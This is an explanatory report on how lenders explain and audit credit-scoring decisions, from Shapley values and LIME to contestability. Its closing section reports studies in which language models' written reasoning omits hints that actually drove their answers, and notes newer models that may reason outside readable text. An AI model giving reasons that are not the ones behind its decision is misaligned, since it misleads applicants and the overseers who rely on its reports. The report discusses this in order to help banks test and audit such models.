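| Give Me Some Credit, consumer borrowers | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% |
| German consumer credit | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 10,503 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% |

The constraints barely reduced performance on the two largest datasets. The German test set had only 300 borrowers, too few to tell whether performance fell. For the Polish companies, the constraints also made the Brier score, which measures the error in the predicted probabilities, 12.9% worse. That would matter to a lender with a fixed limit on the predicted probability, such as 15%, because it needs accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking.

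A constraint makes a model less accurate when the real pattern breaks the rule. In the earlier example, the bank calls people who miss one payment, which makes them less likely to default than people who miss none. A constrained model couldn't learn this pattern, so it would be less accurate while the calls continued but safer if the bank stopped making them.

Constraints alone don't make a boosted model readable, because it still has hundreds of trees. They do rule out some absurd explanations, such as telling Ana that another missed payment would have helped her. But they wouldn't remove the jump to 22%. Her lender's full model already meets the constraints, because adding a factor always raises the risk. The validator would still have to find out why debt and missed payments are so much worse together.

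### Rudin's case against black boxes

Much of the debate over which kind of model to use goes back to Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that people should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. A companion piece, *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), allows black boxes in such decisions only when "absolutely necessary" and doubts that they ever are.

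Rudin argues that a model need not be complex to be accurate. When the data come in a table with meaningful columns, as most credit data do, she expects simple and complex methods to perform about equally well once the data are carefully prepared. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% in performance. The team improved performance far more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and trying again.

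Rudin also argues that an explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong, since an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, people can't tell which cases fall in the other 10%.

The paper's other arguments are more practical. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict reoffending. It needs more than 130 inputs, so if staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. With ten inputs, fewer than one form in ten would. It is also hard to combine a black box with information it doesn't use. If Ana starts a better-paid job next month, a loan officer needs a readable model to see whether the estimate already reflects her prospects, and would otherwise have to guess.

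An explanation of a black box can be true, because some true statements about a model are much simpler than the model. The argument that explanations must be wrong applies to a second model that imitates the first, which is how Rudin defines an explanation. But the lender can also rerun the black box without Ana's missed payments, and if the result is 10%, then "your risk would have been 10%" is exactly right. Other methods, including Shapley values, involve choices that can mislead, so the lender has to test them.

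Most lenders don't fully follow Rudin's advice. Zhao and Cochran report, based on interviews and a few published accounts, that the most common approach is to constrain the model somewhat and also use explanation tools. Banks often limit their models to a fairly small number of inputs, while models with thousands of inputs seem much more common among non-bank lenders.

### The accuracy gap on real credit data

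Lenders can test Rudin's claim about accuracy. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network 0.792. Given a randomly chosen defaulter and a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, the network would rate the defaulter as riskier about 79 times in 100, compared with 73 for logistic regression.

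In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), Baesens, Goethals and colleagues made the largest comparison, testing 33 methods on 14 credit-default datasets. The table shows results from their additional experiment on six large datasets, in which they removed defaulters until the default rate was 15%. XGBoost and CatBoost are boosted-tree programs.

| Source | Data | Readable model | Black box | Difference |
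|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcarva | 20,000 applications, southern Europe | Logistic regression, 0.734 | Neural network, 0.792 | +0.058 |
| Kanziga and colleagues | 30,000 Taiwanese credit cards | Logistic regression, 0.719 | XGBoost, 0.775 | +0.056 |
| Baesens and colleagues | Six datasets of at least 30,000 records | Logistic regression, 0.716 | CatBoost, 0.770 | +0.054 |
| Zhao and Cochran | 424,546 new US credit accounts | Logistic regression, 0.865 | XGBoost, 0.883 | +0.018 |
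| Schwartz and colleagues | Lending Club loans, tested on later years | Explainable boosting machine, 0.674 | XGBoost, 0.669 | −0.006 |

The gap between a black box and an ordinary scorecard is often real, so Rudin's "myth" is too strong. The US gap is smaller, probably in part because Zhao and Cochran built their logistic model much as a bank would, with separate groups and hand-tuned inputs, whereas the XGBoost model had no monotonic constraints and no tight cap on inputs. Comparing a black box with a weak scorecard makes the black box look more necessary than it is.

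The Lending Club result supports Rudin, since the readable model did slightly better than the black box. Schwartz and colleagues also found that ten inputs did about as well as the full set of more than eighty. But plain logistic regression scored 0.665 on the same loans, so the black box had little advantage over even a simple model, and the researchers made little effort to optimise their main models. A better test would compare an additive model with a boosted one on data where scorecards do badly, such as the Taiwanese card data.

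Black boxes also lose their advantage when defaults are rare or the dataset is small. When Baesens and colleagues reduced the default rate from 15% to 0.25%, CatBoost's AUC fell to 0.683, just below logistic regression at 0.689. With only 750 records, the two models performed almost equally, at 0.677 and 0.673. A lender with a small or very safe portfolio therefore has little reason to accept the extra complexity of boosted trees.

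The lender might have more reason to consider TabPFN-3, a newer kind of black box. It scored 0.718 at the lowest default rate and had the best average in the main comparison, 0.764 compared with CatBoost's 0.750. Its developers pre-trained it on a large collection of other tables, and it uses a lender's past loans to make predictions without further training. A validator would have to examine both the pre-trained model and the loans the lender supplied. TabPFN-3 also underestimated the average default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was off by only 0.08. If Ana's lender used TabPFN-3 with a 15% limit and didn't correct the probabilities, it would approve some people whose real risk was above the limit.

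The strongest case for black boxes involves data that don't come in meaningful columns. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) describes a transformer that the digital bank Nubank applied to customers' transactions. The transformer improved the AUC for predicting default by 1.25% over a boosted model, and the bank deployed it for more than 100 million customers. This result doesn't contradict Rudin's claim about simple models, which mainly concerned structured data. A readable model could use the same transactions only after someone had converted them into inputs such as monthly income, and the conversion might lose information.

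### What a higher AUC is worth

To see how the gap between the models would affect lending decisions, Zhao and Cochran simulated a cautious lender that refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 3%. With credit bureau data, the logistic model approved 65.2% of applicants. XGBoost approved 2.5 percentage points more, while approving fewer of the people who went on to default. They estimate that an increase of this size across the US would mean roughly two million more credit cards and 152,000 more mortgages a year. Accuracy therefore matters to applicants too, because even an excellent explanation does little for someone whom a better model would have accepted.

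But a higher AUC doesn't always mean more approvals. When Zhao and Cochran combined a traditional credit score with bank account data, XGBoost again had the higher AUC but approved fewer people than logistic regression at the same 3% limit. For lenders willing to take more risk, the extra approvals shrank or disappeared, and the main benefit was fewer loans to people who would default. The gains may also be somewhat overstated, because the test loans came from the same year as those used to build the models, which tends to improve the results, and the data left out people whom every lender had refused.

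More accurate models can also treat groups less equally. In Alcarva's data, logistic regression approved a disadvantaged group at 0.67 times the rate of other applicants, and with the neural network the ratio fell to 0.58. A training method designed to reduce the difference raised the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, which kept about half of the AUC gain over logistic regression. A lender should compare the versions it could actually use, after any such correction.

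### A scorecard with a correction

Kanziga and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both. Their hybrid starts with a scorecard's estimate and adds a correction from boosted trees trained on the scorecard's errors. On the Taiwanese cards it matched XGBoost, with an AUC of 0.776. For each decision, they also calculated how much came from the readable part:

readable share = scorecard estimate ÷ (scorecard estimate + size of the correction)

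If Ana's lender used its odds-based scorecard, the estimate would be 22.7% and the correction would add 3.3 points, for a total of 26%. The readable share would then be 22.7/26, or 87%. With the cruder scorecard that adds percentage points, the correction would be 11 of the 26 points and the readable share would be 58%. Kanziga and colleagues count a decision as fully interpretable if its readable share is at least 90%, and as driven by machine learning if the share is below 70%.

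Only 6.3% of the Taiwanese cases reached 90%, so the hybrid is much less readable than its design suggests. In survey data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, rural people were 18 percentage points more likely than urban people to get an opaque prediction driven by machine learning, and people with no more than primary education were 32 points more likely than those with more. These predictions were about who had a bank account, because no public African data on loan defaults included the personal details that the researchers needed. A lender using such a model should still check whether its least educated customers are getting the decisions that are hardest to explain.

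### When a black box is justified

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues accept that supervisors may have to trade some explainability for better performance, provided that firms assess the risks and have adequate safeguards. For a decision as serious as Ana's, a lender should meet four conditions before it makes that trade:

1. It has built the best readable model it can, using the same data and as much effort, and has tried to turn whatever the black box found into a curve or a paired term.
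2. The black box still does better on later loans, by more than chance could explain, and the gain shows up as more good loans or fewer bad ones at the lender's own limit.
3. The gain survives any constraints, corrections to the probabilities and fairness measures that the lender will apply in practice.
4. The lender can give each recipient the level of explanation they need, including true and specific reasons for every refusal.

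An AUC difference of 0.01 is a reasonable starting point for judging the second condition, although no single threshold will suit every case. Baesens and colleagues treat models that differ by less than that as practically equivalent, so a lender with a smaller gap should normally choose the readable model. Very large lenders may object that small gains are valuable to them. Nubank's 1.25% improvement was three times that of a typical new model with a significant business effect, which implies that an improvement of about 0.4% can be worth having. At an AUC of 0.75, that is a gain of only 0.003. Such a lender could still justify a black box, but it should have to show the benefit in loans and losses, including what applicants gain.

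The fourth condition doesn't depend on the size of the gap, because the legal duty to give reasons applies however well the model predicts.

Ana's lender doesn't meet the second condition, at least when deciding whom to accept, because a readable model with one paired term makes the same decision as the black box in all eight cases. If the lender also used the estimates to set interest rates, the difference between 23% and 26% would matter, but the odds-based version with one paired term almost removes that difference.

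The conditions are easier to meet for the fraud check that stopped Ana's card at the supermarket. She needs only a level-1 explanation and can release the payment herself, so even a small, reliable improvement in detecting fraud could justify a black box. The conditions are hardest to meet for capital calculations, which need a level-4 explanation on the French scale. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could allow complex models there only for certain types of risk and exposure.

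## Producing the reasons for one decision and checking them against the model

A lender that uses a black box has to work out its reasons from the outside, by running the model on altered versions of an application and watching how the output moves. Most methods follow roughly the same steps:

1. Choose the output to explain, such as the predicted risk of default.
2. Group the inputs into factors that the applicant would recognise.
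3. Choose a baseline, the comparison case against which to measure each factor's effect.
4. Calculate how much each factor contributed to the gap between the applicant and the baseline.
5. Keep the few factors that raised the risk most, and put them into words.
6. Check those reasons against the model.

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure of this kind in 2022, and the bank later applied for a patent. The procedure combines related inputs, such as several measures of credit history, into one factor, compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, and names the factors with the largest Shapley values (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

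### Dividing Ana's 22 points

Lloyd Shapley devised these values in 1953 to divide a total fairly among the players who produced it together. For a loan, the total is the gap between Ana's predicted risk (26%) and that of an applicant with none of her three factors (4%). The calculation starts with that applicant, adds the factors one at a time, and credits each factor with the rise in predicted risk when it is added.

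The number of points a factor adds depends on the order in which the factors are added. Missed payments (M) add 6 points if they come first, but 14 if high debt (D) has already been added. A factor's Shapley value is the average number of points it adds across every possible order. With a short history (H) as the third factor, there are six possible orders.

| Order | Missed payments | High debt | Short history |
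|---|---|---|---|
| D, M, H | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| D, H, M | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| M, D, H | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| M, H, D | 6 | 14 | 2 |
| H, D, M | 16 | 5 | 1 |
| H, M, D | 7 | 14 | 1 |
| **Average** | **10.83** | **8.83** | **2.33** |

The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every set S of factors that leaves out factor i. The term v(S) is the model's prediction for someone with Ana's values for the factors in S and the baseline's values for the rest. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. For missed payments:

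φ(M) = ⅓ (10 − 4) + ⅙ (22 − 8) + ⅙ (12 − 5) + ⅓ (26 − 10) = 10.83

The three values always add up to the whole gap, apart from rounding. High debt and missed payments each get half of the 8 extra points that come from having both.

Ana's case takes eight predictions, but the number doubles with every added input, so SHAP, the usual software, estimates the values by sampling or uses shortcuts that work for tree models. Grouping the inputs can make an exact calculation practical. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) sort a credit record into six groups, so the calculation needs only 64 predictions for each baseline.

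### The baseline can remove a reason

Suppose the lender compares Ana with an applicant who already has high debt and whose risk is 8%, which leaves only 18 points to explain. Missed payments add 14 points if they are counted before the short history and 16 if they are counted after it, so they are assigned the average, 15. The short history is assigned the other 3. Debt is assigned nothing because both applicants have high debt. A letter based on these figures would leave out debt, although the model is unchanged and would have accepted Ana if her debt had been low.

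| Baseline applicant | Risk | Missed payments | High debt | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the factors | 4% | 10.83 | 8.83 | 2.33 |
| High debt | 8% | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| High debt, short history | 10% | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed payments, short history | 12% | 0 | 14 | 0 |

The arithmetic in every row is correct. Each row shows why Ana's risk is higher than a particular person's, and the lender chooses which person to compare her with.

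The same thing happens with more realistic records. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit applications, refused the riskiest 20%, and explained refusals by comparing each applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available credit. When the comparison group was chosen at random from those who had narrowly passed, the delinquency was the leading reason. The researchers then compared the applicant with people whom the model treated more similarly. Their payment histories were closer to the applicant's and they used 27% of their credit on average, and credit use became the leading reason.

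Shanklin and colleagues argue for a baseline close to the approval limit, since a refusal letter should explain how the applicant fell short of qualifying. One of the two example methods in the official commentary on Regulation B also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, while the other uses all applicants. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a baseline near the limit, but its published example used a much stronger profile, with every input at the favourable 75th percentile.

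The argument is sound, but a single applicant near the limit is a poor baseline. In Ana's table, the accepted applicant closest to the 15% limit is the one at 12%, and comparing Ana with that applicant would make debt the only reason. Averaging over several accepted applicants near the limit works better. With equal weight on the 10% and 12% rows above, missed payments get 8 points and debt gets 7. If the lender adds the applicant who has only missed payments (also 10%), both reasons stay on the list but their order changes, with debt getting 9 points and missed payments 5.3.

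Choosing between log-odds and risk as the output also matters more when averaging over several people, because switching from one to the other changes the gap the lender is explaining. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of two people whose log-odds of default are 0 and 4, which correspond to risks of 50% and 98%. Averaging the log-odds gives 2, or a risk of 88%, while averaging the risks gives 74%.

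*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of these methods to unstated choices, including the baseline. A lender should therefore record its baseline, output scale and groups with the model's documentation before it explains any refusals.

### What would have changed the decision

To find a counterfactual explanation, the lender changes something in the application and reruns the model to see whether the decision reverses. This doesn't require a baseline. For Ana, removing either the missed payments or the high debt reverses the decision, but lengthening her credit history doesn't.

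Real inputs have many possible values, so software searches for the smallest change that would alter the decision. Somebody has to define "smallest", for example by deciding whether cutting a debt ratio by five points is a smaller change than waiting a year for a longer history.

Missed payments and debt belong in Ana's notice because they pass this test and have the two largest Shapley values against the 4% baseline. The short history had a minor effect, so the lender can mention it separately or leave it out.

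Ana can pay down her debts. She can't undo a missed payment, but she can dispute one recorded by mistake, so a lender that listed only the things she could change would leave out the entry most worth checking. She can only wait for a longer credit history, and waiting alone wouldn't have been enough.

Counterfactuals can also mislead an applicant. Someone who learns that her account balance was too low will probably assume that any higher balance would be enough. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows that this assumption can be wrong when the boundary between acceptance and refusal is complicated. She might save more than the letter suggested and be refused again. A monotonic constraint on the balance would prevent this if her other details stayed the same.

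The figures also describe the model's estimate of Ana's risk, which can differ from her actual risk. If she paid off her bank debts with an unrecorded loan from her brother, the estimate would fall from 26% to 12%, but her real chance of default might hardly change.

### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates the black box with a simple model that holds only for applicants similar to the one being assessed. The software generates many such applicants, runs them through the black box, and fits a linear formula to the results. The explanation consists of each input's weight in that formula.

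The lender has to choose how similar to Ana the applicants used to fit the formula must be. A formula fitted equally to all eight rows of Ana's table gives missed payments 10.75 points, debt 8.75 and a short history 2.25. One fitted only to Ana and the three applicants who differ from her in a single factor gives 16, 14 and 4. This narrower formula matches those four people exactly but predicts a risk of −8% for someone with none of the factors. The wider formula avoids this impossible result but puts Ana's risk at 23%, not the model's 26%.

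Both versions rank Ana's reasons in the same order, so the letter would be the same. But a lender shouldn't quote LIME's weights to customers as if they were facts about the decision.

### Faithfulness

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list inaccuracy, instability and a tendency to mislead among the limitations of current explanation techniques. The most basic of these is inaccuracy, which means that the model doesn't behave as the explanation implies. A lender can detect this by changing the factors it has named and rerunning the model.

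Ana's letter gives two reasons. If the lender removes both, her risk falls to 5% and she qualifies. If it keeps both and removes her short history instead, her risk is 22% and she is still refused, so the reasons pass both tests. A letter that gave only her short history as the reason would fail, because she would still be over the limit without it.

Ana's Shapley values correctly divide the 22-point gap, but they fail a third test because they don't predict how much her risk would fall if one factor changed. They assign 10.83 points to missed payments, but removing the missed payments lowers her risk by 16, so a lender that used them to tell her "your risk would fall by 11 points" would be wrong. Removing only the debt lowers her risk by 14 points, and removing only the short history lowers it by 4. The three separate reductions add up to 34 points, which is more than her entire risk.

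Shanklin and colleagues constructed a case in which a different explanation of the same output does best on each of three published tests. Their model has four inputs and gives a score of 20. The first test compares the effects an explanation assigns to the inputs with the actual changes in the model's output. The second keeps only the two inputs ranked highest, and the third removes those two.

| Two highest-ranked inputs | Error in predicted effects (lower is better) | Score lost when keeping only these two (lower is better) | Score lost when removing these two (higher is better) |
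|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

So a validator learns little from a firm's report that "our explanations scored well for faithfulness" unless the firm also says which test it used. Shanklin and colleagues think the right test depends on what the firm is claiming when it gives the explanation. For a refusal letter, the removal test seems the most important, since the lender is claiming that the decision depended on the reasons it gave. The test also takes little enough computation to run on every refusal before the letter goes out.

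The case is mathematical, so it can't show how often the tests conflict on real loans. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark that includes a public credit dataset, found that no method for scoring inputs was best in all conditions. It warns that choosing a method by reputation can produce reasons that sound plausible but are wrong.

### Stability

An explanation is unstable if a trivial change to the application produces different reasons. LIME can also give different weights when it is run twice on the same application, because it generates its imaginary applicants at random.

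*Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) proposes a stability index that gives steadier explanations higher scores. LIME's explanations scored as follows on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants.

| Model | Stability of LIME explanations |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.791 |
| CatBoost | 0.713 |
| XGBoost | 0.654 |
| LightGBM | 0.636 |

A random forest averages many separate trees, while the other three are boosted models, which lenders use more often. The explanation method was the same throughout, so the choice of model evidently affects how steady the reasons are. SHAP's explanations scored higher than LIME's overall. But a lender can't tell from an index of 0.654 how many customers would get a different letter.

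A more direct test would be to change each refused applicant's income by 1%, rerun the model and the explanation method, and count how many letters would have a different main reason. Some of the new reasons would be legitimate. If Ana's debt ratio were just above the cut-off for "high", a slightly higher income would remove that factor and lower the model's estimate from 26% to 12%. Her reasons should change in that case because the decision did. A change in reasons is suspicious when the model's output barely changes.

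### Agreement between methods

Different explanation methods applied to the same model can give different answers. Krishna and colleagues named this "the disagreement problem" in a 2022 paper. A lender can detect it by producing the reasons for a decision with two methods and comparing the lists.

The lists match for Ana, but a second constructed case from Shanklin and colleagues shows how badly they can diverge. In that case, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. A delinquency and recent credit enquiries independently add 3 and 2.5, respectively.

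| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A two-reason letter based on Shapley values would name the delinquency and the enquiries, while a letter based on single changes would name the other two factors. If the record of the applicant's credit use was wrong, the Shapley-based letter would give her no reason to check it, even though correcting it would help her more than correcting either item the letter named.

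But single changes can miss factors that Shapley values catch. Suppose a model applies a penalty if an applicant has either of two problems, and she has both. Fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so the single-change method gives neither problem any weight, whereas Shapley values split the penalty between them. A sensible rule for lenders is to calculate both lists and, where they differ, name the leading factors from each. In the four-factor case, that means giving four reasons, which is still within the range described as helpful in the official US commentary.

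The reasons for the same decision can also differ from one model to another. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models that make the same predictions and finds that the influence attributed to each input differs between tree-based, linear and neural models, even after controlling for random variation in training. The explanations may still be sound, since each should describe the model it came from. But a lender can't use the reasons from a simple model to explain a refusal by a complex one, however closely their decisions match.

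For Ana the substitution would do little harm, because the short additive model with one paired term ranks her factors in the same order as the full model. It gives missed payments 10 points, debt 8 and her history 1. A lender would have to check whether the order matches in each case.

### Correlated inputs

Two inputs that carry the same information also cause problems. Typically, an important reason ranks lower than it should because the lender recorded it twice.

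Suppose two credit bureaus report Ana's missed payments, and the model treats her as having missed payments if either report shows them. Her risk is still 26%, but the Shapley values become 10.25 for debt, 2.58 for her short history and 4.58 for each of the two reports. Debt is now the main reason, and a lender that counted the reports separately would rank missed payments well below it. Testing one change at a time is even more misleading, because removing either report alone leaves her risk at 26%, suggesting that missed payments didn't matter at all.

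The remedy is to treat linked inputs as one factor. Sudjianto and Burakov group a borrower's credit limit, balance and utilisation (the balance divided by the limit). Grouping also avoids changing one of these without the others, which would create a record no real person could have, and the model's output for an impossible record isn't evidence of anything. The lender has to calculate the group's value directly, because adding up the two reports gives 9.17 points, while the grouped calculation gives the original 10.83.

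Grouping has a drawback, because a notice has to be specific. The lender can't tell from a high value for the credit-card group whether the problem was a high balance or a low limit, so it needs a further test within the group before writing the notice.

Inputs that overlap only partly are harder to deal with. Missed payments, recent enquiries and heavy credit use can all be signs of the same financial trouble. Once a lender knows about the first two, the third may add little information about whether someone will default, even if it contributes a lot to the model's score. Sudjianto and Burakov measure that added information separately. If people with an otherwise identical record default 10% of the time, and knowing the applicant's credit use raises the estimate to 20%, her odds of default rise by a factor of 2.25.

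They add that this figure is not a reason for refusal, because the reasons must explain the score the lender used. It is more useful to a validator who wants to know whether an input's influence is justified. *Feature salience* (2026) likewise argues that an input can have a large share of the explanation without being informative about the outcome.

### Deliberate manipulation

A manipulated explanation looks normal, so a reader can't spot it in a single letter. In their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) trace the problem to work from 2019 and 2020. Aïvodji and colleagues described "fairwashing", in which a firm uses a second model that looks fair to explain an unfair one. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues then showed that a firm could make SHAP and LIME themselves produce misleading explanations.

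Both explanation methods feed the model artificial records, many of which don't resemble any real applicant. A dishonest firm can exploit this by adding a component that recognises such records and sends them to a harmless model, while a discriminatory model scores the real applicants. The methods then accurately explain the harmless model.

Bordt et al. (2022) pointed out a more ordinary danger. A lender and a refused applicant have opposing interests, and the lender chooses among many defensible explanations. In Ana's case, a lender that wanted to avoid questions about how it treats debt could use the applicant with high debt and a short history as the baseline, and debt's contribution would drop from 8.83 points to 0. Using the 12% applicant as the baseline would do the same for missed payments. An auditor who repeated either calculation would find no mistake.

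The best protection against selective baselines is to fix the method in advance and have someone outside the team rerun a sample of refusals with other baselines. Catching a hidden second model takes more work, but an auditor can look for pairs of real applicants who differ only in one detail, such as their postcode. If their scores differ substantially while the explanations give postcode no weight, something is wrong. Few real applicants match that closely, so the auditor would need many records.

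Popoola and Sheppard conclude that post hoc methods are structurally incapable of certifying that a model's reasoning is fair. That seems right for an outsider who can only query the model. A supervisor with access to the code is in a stronger position, because they can look for a component that sorts real applicants from artificial ones, which has no honest purpose in a lending system. The line-by-line review at the ACPR's level 4 would reveal such a component even when explanations would not.

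### Whether the decision was wrong

Even a faithful, stable and honest explanation may not tell Ana what she most wants to know. The 2017 paper that proposed counterfactual explanations suggested that they could help people contest decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) revisits that claim. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), Freiesleben, Meding and König argue that the help is very limited. They prove theorems about counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors, which looks for a rule under which the model nearly always makes the same decision.

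They call a refusal correct if the applicant's true chance of repaying, given the facts the lender considers, is below the lender's limit. They show that when an explanation conflicts with a sound rule of thumb, such as "people with almost identical records should get the same decision", it follows only that the model is wrong about somebody with a similar record, and it may be right about the person complaining.

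In one of their examples, applicants have a score between 0 and 1 that equals their true chance of repaying, and the lender accepts anyone whose estimated chance is above 50%. For scores below 0.5, the faulty model doubles the true chance. The lender therefore refuses a woman with a score of 0.20, whose estimate is 40%, and accepts a man with a score of 0.26, whose estimate is 52%. The refusal was right, because her true chance of repaying is only 20%. She can fairly object that the two of them are nearly the same, but the lender's mistake was to accept him.

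In the German Credit data, a model refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved a request for 1,382. Asking for 38 marks more shouldn't make anyone a safer borrower, so at least one of the two decisions must be wrong, though the explanation can't show which one.

The example is less alarming than it looks because it came from a single decision tree that the researchers deliberately let grow without limit. The tree was right about 68% of applicants, fewer than the 70% a lender would get right by approving everyone, so no competent validator would pass it. The applicant would also have a better case than the theorem suggests. If the bank stood by the approval at 1,382, it could not defend the refusal at 1,344. Disowning the approval would mean admitting that its model makes elementary errors. In either case, a person should review the file again.

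The theorems don't cover Shapley values, but the conclusion also applies to them. Suppose a lender uses Ana's model in two countries. In the first, 26% of borrowers with all three factors actually default, and in the second only 14% do. Against the same baseline, every Shapley value, counterfactual and LIME weight is the same in both countries because the model is the same, yet refusing Ana is right only in the first. The lender could detect the difference only from repayment records for borrowers like Ana, and it won't have any if it refuses them all.

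Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that could overturn a decision:

- **Wrong facts.** If Ana proves that she never missed a payment, the lender can stand by the refusal only by disputing its own model.
- **Conflicting models.** A lender could train 100 equally good models that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random starting point. If 30 accept the applicant and 70 refuse her, then either the 30 or the 70 are wrong about her. A lender that picked one of them at random therefore had at least a 30% chance of picking one that was wrong.
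- **Facts the model doesn't use.** An applicant might show that she missed the payments while she was in hospital and has paid on time ever since.

To help with the first kind, they want applicants to see the data the lender used and to try a limited number of alternative inputs in the model. This is close to giving applicants counterfactuals on request, so the paper's result undermines explanation methods less than its title suggests. Ana's letter can't prove that the lender was wrong about her, but it gives her a reason to check the record of her missed payments rather than her credit history, because only correcting a mistake in the missed payments would reverse the decision.

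The second kind would be expensive because the lender would have to build and maintain many models to the same standard. It would be most informative for people near the limit, whose outcomes depend on small differences between models.

The third is the hardest to use. A lender seldom has data on how often people default after a particular kind of hospital stay, so it can't rerun the model with the new fact included. Freiesleben and colleagues expect such cases to end in negotiation, with the applicant explaining why the evidence should count and a loan officer deciding how much weight to give it.

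## When a language model makes or explains the decision

A large language model could play three different parts in Ana's refusal, and her lender would need different evidence for each.

| Use | At Ana's lender | What the lender has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | The model reads her file and recommends a refusal | Whether the reasons it writes are the ones that drove the recommendation |
| Explaining | A credit model puts her risk at 26%, and the language model writes the letter | Whether the letter matches the credit model's output |
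| Acting | An agent collects her records, assesses them and sends the letter | What the agent did, and which records affected the result |

Explaining a credit model's decision is the easiest use of a language model to check, because the lender can compare the letter with the credit model's output. When the language model makes the decision itself, the lender has only the decision and the reasons the model wrote for it.

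### How banks use language models

*Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, in which 82% said their organisations already used generative AI for decision-making and 41% reported using agentic AI. The research firm FT Longitude produced the survey with SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI to banks. "Decision-making" could also include asking a chatbot to summarise a file before a credit committee meets.

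Sources with no commercial interest describe more limited use. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite reviews which found that most AI applications in finance improve internal productivity, and that firms are cautious about critical uses, especially those involving customers. Few respondents to the Bank of England's 2026 survey expected to use agents for sensitive activities within a year. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) note in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* that language models aren't standard as stand-alone credit models and usually predict less well from tabular data than established methods do. Lenders are more interested in the models' ability to extract information from text.

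In the vendors' survey, 92% of respondents knew of at least one language model that their bank had developed or was running outside its formal governance. Probably nobody is testing the reasons those models give. The main US guidance on models excludes generative AI, but banks still have to face the risks, as Stanley (2026) points out in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*.

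### Why the written reasons can be wrong

Many language models write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they give an answer. This text influences the answer because each new word depends on all the words before it. But those earlier words also include Ana's application, so a detail in her file can push the model towards "refuse" without appearing in the reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a shortcut from the prompt to the answer. In faithful reasoning, the information that determines the answer passes through the written steps.

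A model can also write a convincing explanation without access to its own calculations, because it has learned from a great deal of text what explanations look like. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), from the Canadian research institute Amii, compares chains of thought to what a tutor might say when helping a student. A chain of thought describes a sensible way to solve the problem, which may not be how the model solved it. The AI developer Anthropic likewise sees no specific reason why the reported reasoning must reflect how the model reached its answer.

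Some newer models may write out less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps. A bank that relied on reading the model's reasoning would then see less of how it reached a decision.

### Tests with planted hints

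To test faithfulness, researchers often ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint about the answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In Anthropic's 2025 test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (2026), which extends the test to more models.

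*Lie to Me* counts a hint as acknowledged only if the model's reasoning depends on it, not if the reasoning just mentions it in passing. A bank should be as strict, because a letter that mentions Ana's missed payments but gives her short credit history as the reason would still mislead her.

A bank can also miss what influenced a model's answer if it reads only the final text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a misleading hint had influenced, all from models whose parameters are public. In 55.4% of them, the model's preliminary thinking mentioned the hint but the final answer didn't, and in another 11.8% neither did. Someone who read only the final answers would have missed the hint's influence about two-thirds of the time. Banks should therefore keep the thinking as well as the answer, although some developers provide only a summary of the thinking.

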